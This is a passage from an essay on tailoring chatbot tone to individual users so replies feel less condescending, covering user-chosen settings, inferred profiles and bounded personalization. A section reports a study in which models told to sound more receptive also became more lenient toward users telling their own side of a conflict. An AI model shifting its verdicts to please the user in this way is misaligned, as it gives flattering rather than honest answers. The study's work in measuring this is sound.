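A person with a strong hostile attribution bias may take kind remarks as insults. If the chatbot removed every remark the person might take that way, they might never learn that some were harmless. Crick and Dodge's model of how people learn from past encounters allows for this, but no one seems to have tested it with chatbots. Kyrychenko and colleagues raise a related concern, that personalization could create feedback loops of negative content for users who like toxic replies.

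However, leaving out "you're not broken" doesn't confirm that the phrase was an insult, just as a friend who stops using a disliked nickname isn't admitting contempt. The objection is stronger when the user asks about other people, but if Ana describes a colleague's ambiguous remark, the model can avoid phrases that annoy her and still tell her that the colleague may have meant well. Her profile should also give less weight to old ratings, since hostile attribution scores change considerably within six months.

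If each user has a different target, there is no common standard for judging a model's replies. A company could report that its model fits users increasingly well while some of them receive replies that most people would find insulting. Outsiders would also struggle to compare two companies' models. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) raises the broader concern that personalized content can create echo chambers and fragment public discourse.

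That broader concern applies more to facts and opinions than to tone. Two people can read the same explanation of a tax rule even if only one of them gets a reassuring opening. To keep models comparable, a company could publish results for the default model on a shared set of questions and report separately how personalization changes the share of users who object.

### Settings, inferred profiles and a shared minimum

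Users can also choose a tone themselves. On December 19, 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT controls that let users choose more, less or default levels of warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*). These controls work with base styles that include professional, friendly, candid and cynical (TechRadar, *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*), and with a user's written instructions and saved memories (OpenAI, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*).

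Settings like these need no ratings, involve no guesses about a user's group, and are easy to change. But none of the four controls is specifically for condescension. Lowering the warmth might remove unwanted comfort, but also friendliness the user likes. A user who wants comfort only after saying they are upset would have to write that as an instruction.

People may not know in advance what they will like. Before the PRISM conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were to them, but these ratings correlated only weakly with how they later judged replies. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, models or task design may explain part of the mismatch. The default still matters because many users will never open the settings. OpenAI changed the default tone with GPT-5.3 Instant less than three months after it added the controls.

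An inferred profile can help people who never change the settings, and may capture preferences they would find hard to describe. It may also be wrong in ways they can't see. The two approaches work better together if the system shows its guess and asks before applying it: "You seem to prefer answers without reassurance. Should I leave it out?" Ana can then decline, or say that she minds reassurance only in answers about work.

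| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-chosen settings | The user decides and can change them at any time | Many people won't use them, and general controls don't target condescension |
| Inferred profile | Needs little effort and can learn specific preferences | Needs personal data and can be wrong without the user knowing |
| Shared minimum with individual adjustment above it | Protects people whose profiles are wrong or missing | Someone has to decide what belongs in the minimum |

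*Personalisation within bounds* offers a framework for the last of these approaches. The company that provides the model must restrict content that is very likely to be illegal. Within those restrictions, this company, or one that builds an app on its model, can adopt further rules. Users can then set their own preferences within all of these limits. According to the paper, tone and style are among the things that could be left entirely to users. OpenAI similarly describes its Model Spec as giving users and developers control within clear boundaries.

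For condescension, the minimum could forbid a model from mockingly imitating a user's dialect or from leaving out technical content because the user is disabled. Above that minimum, reassurance, enthusiasm and the amount of explanation could vary. A user who wanted sarcasm could ask for it, but the system should not conclude from a few high ratings that someone enjoys being belittled. This rule would also prevent the re-ranking problem, in which the system looks for harsher replies when a user's sensitivity is low.

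### Sounding receptive without agreeing more

A model adjusted to sound less dismissive might also change its answers and start telling people they are right. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested whether tone and answer can be separated. They studied conversational receptiveness, the use of language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with another person's view. For example, someone can say "I can understand why you like the poem" and then explain what is wrong with it.

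The researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts in which the top comment said yes, and had a language model rewrite those comments in a more receptive style without changing the verdict. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet they scored higher on common measures of social sycophancy, because these measures count validation, positive wording and indirectness as signs of undue deference. A developer who used such a measure to prevent flattery could penalize tactful disagreement.

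In a follow-up experiment, 200 people each compared five pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair said the poster was in the wrong, but one was more receptive. Participants rated the quality of the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. For replies written by models, the gain was only 0.13 points. The researchers think this may be because the models' original replies were already much more receptive than the human ones. Participants also expected the poster to be more likely to listen to the receptive versions. These preferences held among participants who agreed that the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy with the poster doesn't explain them.

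The researchers then tried to make two current models more receptive, and measured whether the models also became more deferential. They gave each model the same conflict twice, once as told by the user and once as a neutral account in the third person, and compared the verdicts:

deference = share of cases where the model blames the user less in the user's own telling + ½ × share where the verdict is the same

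A score of 0.5 means that the user's perspective makes no difference on balance.

| Deference | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Told to be more receptive | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Answers first, then rewrites the answer receptively | 0.48 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.56 means that when the user told the story, Claude was more lenient 12 percentage points more often than it was harsher. Simply telling the models to be receptive therefore affected their verdicts. When they wrote an answer first and then revised only its wording, their replies became much more receptive but their verdicts hardly changed.

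This is good evidence that a reply can seem less dismissive without agreeing more, at least for moral advice. It's weaker evidence about condescension, because the participants judged replies to someone else's post and nobody asked them whether the replies talked down to that person. Phrases such as "I can understand why" may also annoy people who dislike "you're not broken". Even with an average gain of 0.13 points for model replies, a sizable minority could have preferred the originals.

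The answer-first method would also suit personalization. A model could write one answer and then adjust only the wording for each user, with a check that the facts, level of detail and verdict stay the same. For example, it might leave out the reassurance for Ana but include it for someone else.

To test whether adjusting replies to each user reduces condescension, researchers could have people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how condescending the replies are. The chatbot would adjust some replies to the user's own profile and some to a stranger's, and leave the rest unadjusted, in random order. Suppose users object to 20% of the unadjusted replies, 12% of those adjusted to a stranger's profile and 11% of those adjusted to their own. Most of the improvement would then come from changes that suit people in general, and the developer could make those changes for everyone without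 storing any profiles. If the figures were 20%, 19% and 11%, nearly all of the improvement would come from using the user's own profile.
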